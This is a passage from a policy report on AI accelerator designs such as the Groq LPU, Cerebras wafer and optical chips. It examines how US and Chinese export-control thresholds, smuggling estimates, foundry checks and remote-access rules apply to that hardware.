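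Cerebras sells its systems and also rents them out. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of its computing capacity through 2028, which makes Cerebras more than a curiosity. Its growth is limited by how much SRAM fits on the chip. A newer manufacturing process added only 10% to the 2021 version's 40 GB, and Cerebras can't make the chip larger than the wafer. More orders like OpenAI's would make Cerebras more important, while longer conversations would make it less so because their caches take up more of the SRAM.

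### NVIDIA's Rubin CPX

NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a GPU for processing very long prompts. That work needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA planned to use 128 GB of GDDR7, the type of memory used in gaming cards, instead of expensive HBM.

The advertised speed was up to 30,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the memory bandwidth at about 2,000 GB/s, so the chip could do up to 15,000 operations for each byte it read from memory. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, and each token needs two operations per weight, or four per byte. The chip would therefore have to process about 3,750 tokens together to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A model easily has that many to process together when it reads a large program's source code, but not when it writes an answer.

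NVIDIA claimed that the CPX would handle attention three times as fast as its GB300 systems. This was a projection for a chip that nobody could buy yet, not a measured result on a complete task.

NVIDIA planned to release the CPX at the end of 2026, but seems to have postponed or dropped it. The company's description of its new platform, published with the LPU in March, assigns prompt processing to standard Rubin GPUs and does not include the CPX. A worse HBM shortage could revive the idea, but prefix caching reduces the need for a separate chip to process prompts, because a system can reuse stored results instead of processing the same prompt again.

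### Optical chips

An optical chip multiplies numbers by dimming light. The brightness of a beam represents an input, and the fraction of the beam that a component lets through represents a weight, so the brightness of the light that emerges represents their product. A detector adds several products by collecting the light from several beams. Electronic circuits still have to store the numbers and convert them into light and back.

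In April 2025, engineers at the American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that their optical processor had run an image-recognition network, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. The processor was nearly as accurate as 32-bit electronics. This is one of the strongest results so far for an optical chip, because earlier ones had mostly handled much simpler tasks.

The optical processor performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion per watt on 16-bit numbers and is 15 times as fast overall. The optical processor also holds only 65,536 weights at a time. To generate each token with a 70-billion-weight model, it would have to load new weights more than a million times, so faster multiplication would hardly help.

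Lightmatter's processor is a prototype, and the company mainly sells optical links between chips. The German company Q.ANT delivered an optical processor to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in 2025, but production remains tiny. Optical processors would become more important if engineers greatly reduced the energy needed to convert signals between light and electricity, or if a valuable neural network could reuse a small set of weights many times. For now, light is much more likely to matter for connecting chips than for computing.

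### Neuromorphic and analogue chips

Neuromorphic chips save energy when most of a network is idle, because a circuit works only when a pulse arrives. In February 2025 a team that included an Intel researcher reported preliminary results for a language model on Intel's Loihi 2, which is still a research chip. The model ran up to three times as fast as ordinary language models on a small GPU and used half the energy. However, it had only 370 million weights, and the team had chosen a design that avoids matrix multiplication.

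Analogue chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, a measure of how easily current flows through it. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The multiplication therefore happens in the memory, so the chip doesn't have to move the weights to a separate processor.

In 2023, IBM ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights on five analog in-memory chips, with accuracy close to that of ordinary software. The chips reached up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, about four times an H100's peak on 8-bit numbers. But they are prototypes, and a 70-billion-weight model is more than 1,500 times as large as the speech network. The chips would be more useful if their cells held values more precisely or if there were demand for small, fixed networks in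 battery-powered devices, and less useful if the weights changed often.

IBM's better-known result with language models came from NorthPole, a "brain-inspired" chip that uses neither pulses nor analogue signals. In 2024, a set of 16 NorthPole chips ran a model of three billion weights at a combined rate of more than 28,000 tokens a second. NorthPole keeps the weights in SRAM beside its arithmetic circuits, so this result is better evidence for the idea behind the LPU than for neuromorphic computing.

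| Candidate | Work it suits | Software | Memory per chip | Interconnect | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | Writing answers | CUDA | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 2,500 GB/s per chip | Full production |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | Training and inference | Cerebras's own | 44 GB of SRAM | Mostly within the wafer | On sale |
| Rubin CPX | Reading prompts | CUDA | 128 GB of GDDR7 | Ordinary server links | Doubtful |
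| Lightmatter's processor | Small networks | Standard AI programs | 65,536 weights at a time | Untested at scale | Prototype |
| Loihi 2 | Networks that are mostly idle | Specialised | Very small | Over 1,000 chips in one system | Research only |

Officials should already be watching the LPU and the Cerebras wafer, because only these two combine commercial production with good results on large language models.

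### Does the LPU need a licence for China?

The LPU's TPP is easy to calculate. Each tray of eight chips performs 9,600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 1,200 trillion per chip, the figure that StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* also gives:

1,200 × 8 = 9,600.

This TPP is twice the limit of 4,800, so exporters need a licence to send the chip to China. NVIDIA's speed for a full rack of 256 chips gives a slightly higher TPP of about 9,840 per chip. Even if that speed included the doubling for skipped zeros, the TPP would be 4,920, still above the limit.

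The LPU is within both limits of the January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200. Its TPP is well below the limit of 21,000. The other limit is 6,500 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth. The LPU has no DRAM of its own, and its links to ordinary memory elsewhere in the tray carry only 2,500 GB/s in total, so it meets this limit however BIS counts those links.

The LPU may be too new to qualify under the rule. In its summary, BIS limited the rule to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule in January, and NVIDIA announced the LPU in March. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher treats the date as a binding condition in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). On that reading, a licence application for the LPU would face a presumption of denial. But the amended regulations include the performance limits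 and required certificates but no such date, so an exporter could argue that a later chip qualifies.

The LPU is thus still subject to export controls, and it is uncertain whether it even qualifies for case-by-case review. If it did, exports to China would be capped at half of American sales, which would keep them low at first because full production began only in August. A version made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* argues that the cap favours large companies, since a start-up must win American customers from NVIDIA and AMD before it can export to China.

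### Reports of LPU sales to China

In March 2026 Reuters reported that NVIDIA was preparing Groq chips for the Chinese market. A source told Reuters that the chips were neither slower nor unique to China and could work in different systems, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026). Two days after the report, Jensen Huang called it "totally false", according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version* (2026).

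The Information, citing two NVIDIA employees, reported in August that NVIDIA would begin shipping small batches of the LPU by the end of the year and that Chinese customers had already placed several orders. The chip already complied with American rules, so NVIDIA had left it unchanged. It had rewritten the software that divides the work so that the LPU could run beside processors available in China, where NVIDIA can't sell its Rubin GPUs. It was unclear whether the Chinese government would allow the purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*.

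Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026) reported that an NVIDIA spokesperson called The Information's reporting incorrect and said the company had no LPU sales in China and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". Tom's Hardware noted that this denial was narrower than Huang's in March. The wording would still allow NVIDIA to sell the standard chip in China later, and both reports had described an unchanged chip, but no public evidence shows that NVIDIA has shipped LPUs there.

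The claim that the unchanged chip complied with the rules is also doubtful. A TPP of 9,600 requires a licence, so the employees may have meant only that NVIDIA could apply for one. NVIDIA has since stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Any LPUs would have to work with GPUs that Chinese companies already own or with Chinese processors.

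### Where the measures break down

The LPU's 150,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth is 31 times that of the H200, yet none of it counts towards the limit because it comes from SRAM. Counting SRAM bandwidth towards the limit wouldn't work, because every GPU also uses a little very fast SRAM for temporary results, whereas the LPU keeps the model's weights there. A useful measure would have to combine the speed of the memory with the share of a model that fits in it, and that share depends on the model.

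The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres has a similar problem. Morrison Foerster reported a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which equals 1,250 LPUs or about 760 H100s. The rule treats these two groups as equal, although the LPUs have 74 times the memory bandwidth of the H100s and about a hundredth of the memory capacity. The LPUs would be far better at answering a few users very quickly but nearly useless for training a large model.

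Rating chips one at a time also misses the value of combining them. An H20 has plenty of memory for key-value caches but little arithmetic speed, and an LPU has the opposite strengths. A Chinese company that already owned thousands of H20s might gain more from some LPUs than one would expect from either chip's rating. The gain would depend on software like the program NVIDIA allegedly rewrote.

TPP works better for the Cerebras wafer, although the result depends on what counts as one chip. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but this figure assumes that the chip skips many operations on zeros, and BIS does not count the skipped operations. Even an eighth of that speed gives a TPP of 250,000, more than 50 times the limit, so the wafer needs a licence on any reasonable count. The speed used matters more for the data-centre threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which 48 wafers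 would reach at the lower speed and only six at the advertised one.

Other designs have no clear bit length.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,200 × 8 | 9,600 | Ignores SRAM |
| Rubin CPX | 30,000 × 4 | Up to 120,000 | Speed may include skipped zeros |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 15,625 × 16 or more | At least 250,000 | One chip is a whole wafer |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 × 16 | 1,048 | Brightness has no exact bit length |
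| Loihi 2 | None agreed | Unclear | Pulses replace multiplication |

Lightmatter's 16 bits describe the format of the numbers entering the chip, but noise in the light limits the precision inside it. If an official decided that the light carried only eight useful bits, the TPP would be 524. On Loihi 2, a pulse either arrives or does not, so the chip can add a weight to a running total without multiplying. An engineer could count that as a multiplication by one or leave it out. These differences have no practical effect yet because both chips are far too slow to matter, but an optical chip 20 times as fast would exceed the 4,800 limit at either 16 or eight bits.

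### Ordinary memory becomes scarce

AI demand has also affected ordinary parts. DRAM, which is in every phone, became scarce and expensive as manufacturers switched production to HBM. The price trend gave forecasters no reason to expect this. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM became 36% cheaper each year, so its price would normally fall by about a tenth in three months. In the last quarter of 2025, by the estimate AI Frontiers cited, it rose by 50%. On Farmer and Lafond's logarithmic scale, that was a departure from the trend of about 0.52 in one quarter, compared with a typical 0.38 for an entire year.

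Chips without HBM will not necessarily solve the problem, because systems built with them can still use a lot of DRAM. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) treats the LPU as a sign that inference will use memory differently, but each LPU tray can hold up to 256 GB of DRAM for its accelerators and 128 GB for its CPU. A full rack of 32 trays could contain about 12,300 GB of DRAM, 96 times its SRAM.

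Ordinary memory now meets the definition of significant hardware because AI depends on it, few companies make it, and nothing else can replace it cheaply. But it would be a poor target for export thresholds, since the same chips go into phones and China has its own manufacturer, CXMT. A forecast of memory supply is more useful to officials, because a shortage limits how many accelerators anyone can build, whatever their TPP.

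### CPUs for AI agents

AI agents also increase the work CPUs do. To fix a program, an agent writes some code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. The accelerator runs the model, but a CPU runs the code, searches the files and operates the other tools.

*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, published in November 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel, measured several kinds of AI agent and found that work on the CPU took up to 90.6% of the total time. At that level, even an infinitely fast accelerator would save less than a tenth of the time. The study shows that CPUs can be the bottleneck but not that they usually are, since 90.6% was the highest result and Intel, which sells CPUs, has an interest in the finding.

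The evidence that CPUs are becoming significant is weaker than the evidence for memory. Several companies make good server CPUs, and a buyer can often switch between them. TPP is also the wrong measure of how well a CPU searches files or runs ordinary code. The CPUs that approached the limits in CSET's *A Growing Yard* did so because of their matrix units, which don't help with those tasks.

### Judgments that depend on algorithms

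Some judgments about these chips are firm because they follow from physics or published numbers. SRAM needs much more silicon than DRAM to store the same amount of data, and newer manufacturing processes have barely shrunk SRAM cells. The LPU's TPP is above 4,800. Optical and analogue chips will not run many large language models in the next year or two, because their makers would first have to build far bigger versions and then find factories to produce them.

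The LPU's importance is less certain, because it depends on language models writing one token at a time, as today's do. In May 2025, Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, which instead starts with a rough block of text and improves all of it in several passes. If a model with 8-bit weights worked on 300 tokens in each pass, it would do about 600 operations per byte, enough to make arithmetic the limit on an H100. Fast memory would then matter much less, and TPP would again be a fairly good guide.

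Smaller weights would have the opposite effect. Some researchers train models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, which take about 1.6 bits each. 70 billion such weights need 14 GB, so they would fit on a single Cerebras wafer, or on 28 LPUs instead of 140. These models also need almost no multiplication, which would suit neuromorphic chips and make TPP a worse measure. The largest AI companies have not adopted this approach for their main models, but a new algorithm can spread through software within months, while designing a new chip takes years.

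## Tracking and controlling hardware without a reliable forecast, 2023–2026

Officials who can't tell which accelerator will matter next can still count existing chips and track where they go. They can also write rules that rely less on prediction, for example by treating every advanced chip as controlled until someone shows it is harmless. The United States introduced several such rules in 2025 and 2026.

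### Counting AI chips

No government publishes a count of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate it from sales. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, starts with a manufacturer's revenue, divides it among the chip models on sale, and divides each share by an estimated price. This works best for NVIDIA, which sells its chips to others. Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own data centres, so Epoch AI infers their number from suppliers' revenue and analysts' reports.

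The number of chips means little on its own, because a B300 does about 15 times as much arithmetic as an H20. Researchers therefore convert each model into H100-equivalents, dividing its peak arithmetic speed by that of an H100. For example, NVIDIA reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter ending in April 2025. At about $12,000 each, that gives

$4.6 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 383,000 chips,

383,000 × (148 ÷ 989) ≈ 57,000 H100-equivalents.

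The price is a guess, and if the average was $10,000, NVIDIA sold 20% more chips than estimated. The choice of unit matters far more. The same chips equal about 458,000 H100s when measured by memory bandwidth, eight times as many as when measured by arithmetic performance. The arithmetic figure is a better guide to how large a model the buyers could train, and the bandwidth figure is a better guide to how fast they could generate text.

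In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a six-month-old count leaves out about 45% of current computing power.

Another method tracks chips through the data centres that house them. Epoch AI finds large data centres using satellite photographs, permits and company announcements, and estimates a site's power partly from its cooling equipment. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 71,000 of them. Unlike sales figures, this method shows where chips are, but it misses most of them. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that its list of AI supercomputers covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total performance.

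### What the counts leave out

Sales estimates usually cover only data-centre accelerators, so they would omit a million RTX 4090 gaming cards even if Chinese workshops had rebuilt every card for use in servers.

Counting every chip would also be misleading. By Apple's rating, 100 million iPhone 15 Pros have as much arithmetic speed as 1.8 million H100s, but nobody could combine the phones into anything as useful. Researchers have to decide which chips people could realistically use together, and officials make much the same judgement when they write a control list. A new design can also be on the list but badly measured. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU counts as 0.6 of an H100 by arithmetic speed, although its memory is about 45 times as fast as an H100's.

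In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) compared shipments with known sites and estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has consistently found more GPUs leaving factories than data centres outside China report having. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million H100s, or more H100-equivalents if many of the chips were newer. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled through 2025.

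Chips that have been shipped but don't appear at known sites may not have been smuggled, because they can sit in warehouses waiting for power, and many owners don't publicise their data centres. Trade statistics are better evidence. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times as much as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as a Taiwanese import in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

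The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign of AI hardware. This price fits a server with eight GPUs, though they call it the price of a chip. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 GPUs.

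The prices make it likely that many of these were AI servers. They do not show how many were illegal, since the United States allowed some sales of the H200 to China in 2026. Nanos and colleagues also believe that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source, but the details are in data that their firm sells.

### Training over the internet

Both kinds of count are based on the assumption that large AI work happens in large buildings. Distributed training could weaken that assumption by letting people in many places train one model together.

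In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different text and combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights, one set of corrections, at 16 bits each, takes 144 GB. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take about 19 minutes, while a training step should take seconds.

Newer methods let each participant train alone for dozens of steps and then send only the largest changes. If a participant sends 2% of the numbers, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position, the message shrinks to about 2.5 GB and takes 20 seconds to send. The participants' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, but in experiments the model still learned nearly as well.

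In March 2026 the start-up Covenant AI described a 72-billion-weight model, Covenant-72B, as the product of the largest run of this kind so far. Anyone could join without permission, and the participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight and token, the run took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computation.

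The machines were not very ordinary either. Training usually needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 1,150 GB for this model. If each participant holds a complete copy, each would need the memory of 48 RTX 4090s, so someone with a gaming computer could not have taken part. For now, hardware tracking can miss distributed training of medium-sized models. Distributed training would matter more for controls if a company used it to join several data centres that each looked too small to worry about.

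### Sophgo and the chip in Huawei's processor

Counting also fails when a manufacturer doesn't know what it is making. TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, and US rules barred it from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. In October 2024, a chip made by TSMC was found in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor.

According to Taipei Times (2024), TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips matching the one in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had complied with the law. Reuters could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei.

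Sophgo has links to Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines. Mining chips are useless for neural networks, so a watch list of hardware would rightly have left them out. But a company that designs them learns how to order advanced chips from TSMC, and it can use that experience for a different product. In this case, skills and contacts gained from Bitcoin mining may have been put to use in AI.

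The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 27 companies that day, including Sophgo, in two rules. One rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), covered 16 organisations in China and Singapore. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, BIS's reasons for listing those 16 include support for China's advanced chips and a risk of diversion to Huawei.

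The listing came late, after Huawei had obtained the roughly two million TSMC dies that IFP counted. Officials already knew that chips of this kind were important and had restricted them more than two years earlier, but they had not found a reliable way for TSMC to recognise such a chip.

### Controlled until shown otherwise

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the earlier checks failed. The 2023 warning to foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, covered only products with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and over 50 billion transistors. A chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a plain die and have another company package it with HBM or a second die.

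Foundries could not easily check a chip's performance themselves, so a dishonest customer could give them a low figure. Contracts might forbid foundries from analysing a customer's design, and it is hard to work out a chip's speed from the design files anyway.

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, the rule presumes that the chip is a data-centre AI chip above the limit. The presumption applies whatever the destination. The exporter needs a licence wherever one would be necessary for such a chip, unless one of these exceptions applies:

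- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies for a temporary "authorised" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

The transistor count is an estimate, the area of the silicon multiplied by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits up to about 91 million. The limit therefore works out at

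30 billion ÷ 91 million ≈ 330 mm².

A foundry can measure this without knowing what the chip does. The main die of a large AI processor is usually bigger, so an order like Sophgo's would probably need a licence now.

The limit also covers many harmless chips. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion transistors. To accommodate such chips, BIS approved 33 designers at the start, including Apple, NVIDIA and Boeing. It also approved Block, an American payments company that designs Bitcoin-mining chips. Approval depends mainly on a company's record, ownership and customers, so BIS partly judges which companies are trustworthy instead of forecasting which hardware will matter.

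The rules still rely on some prediction, because the limit for chips without HBM is set to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. This schedule raises the limit by a third over four years. At that rate it would take almost ten years to double, and transistor counts in ordinary chips grow much faster. Unless BIS changes the schedule, more and more ordinary products will have to rely on approved designers.

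The approval process has already taken longer than planned. Designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries could use the authorised status until 13 April 2026 if the foundry reported on them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). After that, they would have to apply for approval, and the status would last only 180 days from the application. Six days before the deadline, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved it to 31 December. BIS wanted more time to process applications and expected the extension to lead to about 20 more approved designers.

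### A limit on rented computing

A foundry check cannot stop a Chinese company from renting legally exported chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in November 2026 with a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.

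The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced AI chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese. The bureau will review applications case by case.

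The limit, 12,000,000 TPP in total, equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H200s.

At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H200s could repeat the Covenant-72B training run in about 18 days or train Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about 12 weeks. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them 53 years. The limit therefore prevents the largest training runs at any one site but still allows useful models to be trained.

BIS anticipated that a customer could rent just under the limit at several places, so the limit applies to the total across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Distributed training makes that definition hard to apply. If two data centres belong to different companies and exchange a few gigabytes every several minutes, an official could call them linked, but each owner might in good faith see only a customer sending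 files. About 190 such sites could train a model like Grok 4 in 100 days, if communication caused no delay. An operation of that size would be difficult to hide, but smaller ones would be easier.

The rule covers only chips on the control list. Someone could therefore fill a data centre with unlisted chips and rent all of it to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule. The H20's specifications put it just outside the list. About 5,070 H20s add up to 12,000,000 TPP, and they have 5.6 times the total memory bandwidth of 758 H200s. NVIDIA made the H20 for China and few foreign data centres would choose it, but the example shows that an aggregate limit has the same gaps as the list it relies on.

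In a data centre with both listed and unlisted chips, the total also depends on which chips officials count. Suppose a customer rents 500 H200s and 2,000 H20s. The H200s alone come to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but the H20s bring the total to 12.6 million. If officials count only listed chips, a customer can easily get more computing power without a licence by adding unlisted ones.

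The licence requirement also covers chips already abroad. An owner who starts renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. The GPUs that run these systems can be used to train a language model later the same day, so the exemption works only if someone knows what the customer is running.

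The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion too high. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also removed some of the ways foundries could overcome the 2025 presumption when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

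### The Megaspeed listing

Officials can also restrict individual companies. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and six affiliated organisations to the Entity List over concerns that advanced accelerators were going to China. Shilov (2026) points out in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the listing may not stop the company from getting weaker accelerators.

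An Entity List entry can cover every item under American export rules or only some. The narrower kind makes little sense here, because a rule that took effect the same month already required exporters to get a licence to send the best AI chips to a non-American company in Singapore. A listing could have made the most difference for chips below the limits, but a narrower one may leave those out.

If officials distrust a company enough to name it, they have less reason to also rely on a performance threshold. A full ban would harm Megaspeed more, but officials would not have to predict which chips the company might find useful.

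### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The list names broad types of technology, as the American list of 2018 did. ChinaTalk reported in October that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, so the Chinese list, unlike the American one, has some effect before it is final.

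The United States and China treat remote access in opposite ways. The American rule limits how much computing power a Chinese company can use in another country, even if the chips never move. The Chinese draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This would let China sell a restricted model's output abroad without exporting the model, much like the remote use of chips that the United States is trying to stop.

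China's draft also exempts technology that companies have already published, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption avoids trying to control information that anyone can copy, but it makes the list depend on officials spotting an important technology before its developers publish it. That is a harder forecasting problem than the one American officials face with chips.

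### Comparing the options

Each way of writing a rule moves the prediction somewhere else.

| Option | What officials still have to predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad presumption | Roughly which manufacturing processes and chip sizes matter | Covers many harmless products |
| Aggregate limit | How much total computing power is dangerous | Customers can split their orders |
| Case-by-case orders | Very little in advance | Officials act after the problem appears |
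| Scheduled reviews | Changes until the next review | Reviews slip, and companies design around the limits in between |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Which machines factories will need in five to ten years | Needs allies, and machines already sold keep working |

Broad presumptions suit manufacturing best, because few foundries can make advanced chips and those foundries can measure what they make. Such presumptions would work badly for computer retailers, because there are too many of them and they sell too many ordinary products.

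An aggregate limit avoids arguing over each chip, but a fixed limit becomes stricter as hardware improves and looser as algorithms improve. At the B300's TPP of 56,000, it takes only about 214 chips to reach 12,000,000, and they fill about three racks. If chips keep improving and the limit stays the same, small cloud companies will eventually need licences to serve a single Chinese customer. On the algorithm side, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, 758 H200s could do two years from now what takes about 6,100 today. BIS might therefore have good reasons both to raise the limit and to lower it.

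Case-by-case orders are the most flexible option. The letters that restricted the H20 in April 2025 let the government act without publishing a new threshold, but by then Chinese companies had bought roughly a million of the chips. Companies also can't plan for this kind of restriction before they receive a letter.

Case-by-case licensing is slower but gives officials more information. BIS adopted it in January 2026 for H200-class exports to China. The Federal Register text requires exporters to show that the sales will not take manufacturing capacity from American customers and that the buyer will screen its own users for unauthorised remote access. Such conditions can address problems that no chip specification covers, but they depend on the honesty of a buyer whom American officials may not be able to inspect.

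Scheduled reviews would have helped with the link-speed test of 2022 and the missing limit on memory bandwidth. But they are only useful if officials have the staff and data to carry them out. The frequent reviews of computer limits in 2000 relied mostly on manufacturers' plans. BIS's delay with approved designers suggests that staff time is still short.

Controls on chipmaking equipment require the least knowledge of chip design. A factory uses the same lithography machines to make GPUs, ASICs and chips like the LPU, so officials don't have to predict which will become significant. The controls also change slowly, because a new generation of machines takes years to develop. China's shortage of advanced chips in 2026 is due in large part to the machines the controls kept it from buying. But the controls do nothing about smuggled or rented chips, and Chinese factories made 7-nanometre chips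 with machines they already had.

Equipment controls and the foundry presumption look like the strongest pair for AI data centres, because both act on the few places that make advanced chips. The aggregate limit is a useful addition as long as BIS revises it. None of the three would have kept a $249 Jetson out of a Russian drone, since NVIDIA is an approved designer and the module is legal to sell almost everywhere.

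### Costs to companies

Rules that depend less on forecasts tend to be broader, which raises compliance costs for companies. BIS expected the foundry rule to add 375 licence applications a year, which is few for an industry of that size. The remote-access rule has cost companies much more.

Companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business within about two weeks of the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings. That figure includes delayed business that may return once licences arrive, so the lasting loss is probably smaller.

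Nanos and colleagues describe the effect on suppliers, drawing partly on Korean press reports. NVIDIA reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the rule, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans.

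NVIDIA may lose little, because other customers want the chips. Owners of half-finished data centres have fewer choices, since they can't move the buildings to another country. American cloud companies could gain, because they still don't need a licence to import chips into the five countries.

Companies also face legal uncertainty. Morrison Foerster says BIS made contestable claims about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers were legal, although the agency had told companies since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. A company that relied on that advice now has to decide whether to apply for a licence, drop the customer or challenge BIS.

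AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese companies may adapt too, by training models in China and running them abroad. They would then be training on China's scarcer chips, which is the rule's purpose, but they would also have another reason to buy from Huawei.

### Are imperfect thresholds good enough?

Supporters of compute controls can accept considerable error in the thresholds. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that large-scale AI needs thousands of advanced chips in buildings that outsiders can detect. If so, a threshold only has to make it hard to collect tens of thousands of these chips. Missing gaming cards or a training run like Covenant-72B matters little, because neither comes close to the computing power used for the largest models.

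Del Sozzo and colleagues are more sceptical and argue that controls of this kind rarely hold for long. Their measurements show how unstable the American controls have been. The gap between the best NVIDIA chip sold in the United States and the best one China could buy shrank sharply when the US government allowed H200 sales to China. That change came entirely from a trade decision, not from any change in technology.

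The disagreement is partly about what the controls are for. If the aim is to stop China from ever building advanced AI, the sceptics are clearly right, since Chinese companies have released strong models throughout. But the supporters have better evidence if the aim is to delay China's progress and make it more expensive, because Chinese companies have had to use slower chips, pay smugglers and rent computers in other countries.

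The largest known failures had little to do with bad forecasts, because the chips behind SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt estimate and the dies that reached Huawei were already restricted. The smuggled chips would total about 1,400 times the November limit. A more accurate threshold would not have stopped those shipments, but better checks on buyers might have stopped some of them.

The case for imperfect thresholds also depends on the most capable AI continuing to need very large data centres. Today a company would need about 190 sites, each just below the limit, to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. If the computing power needed for the same result keeps halving every eight months, it would need 24 sites in two years and three in four years. By then the leading models will probably be far better than Grok 4, which is some reassurance to officials who worry about falling behind, but not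 to those who worry about the misuse of a model as capable as Grok 4.
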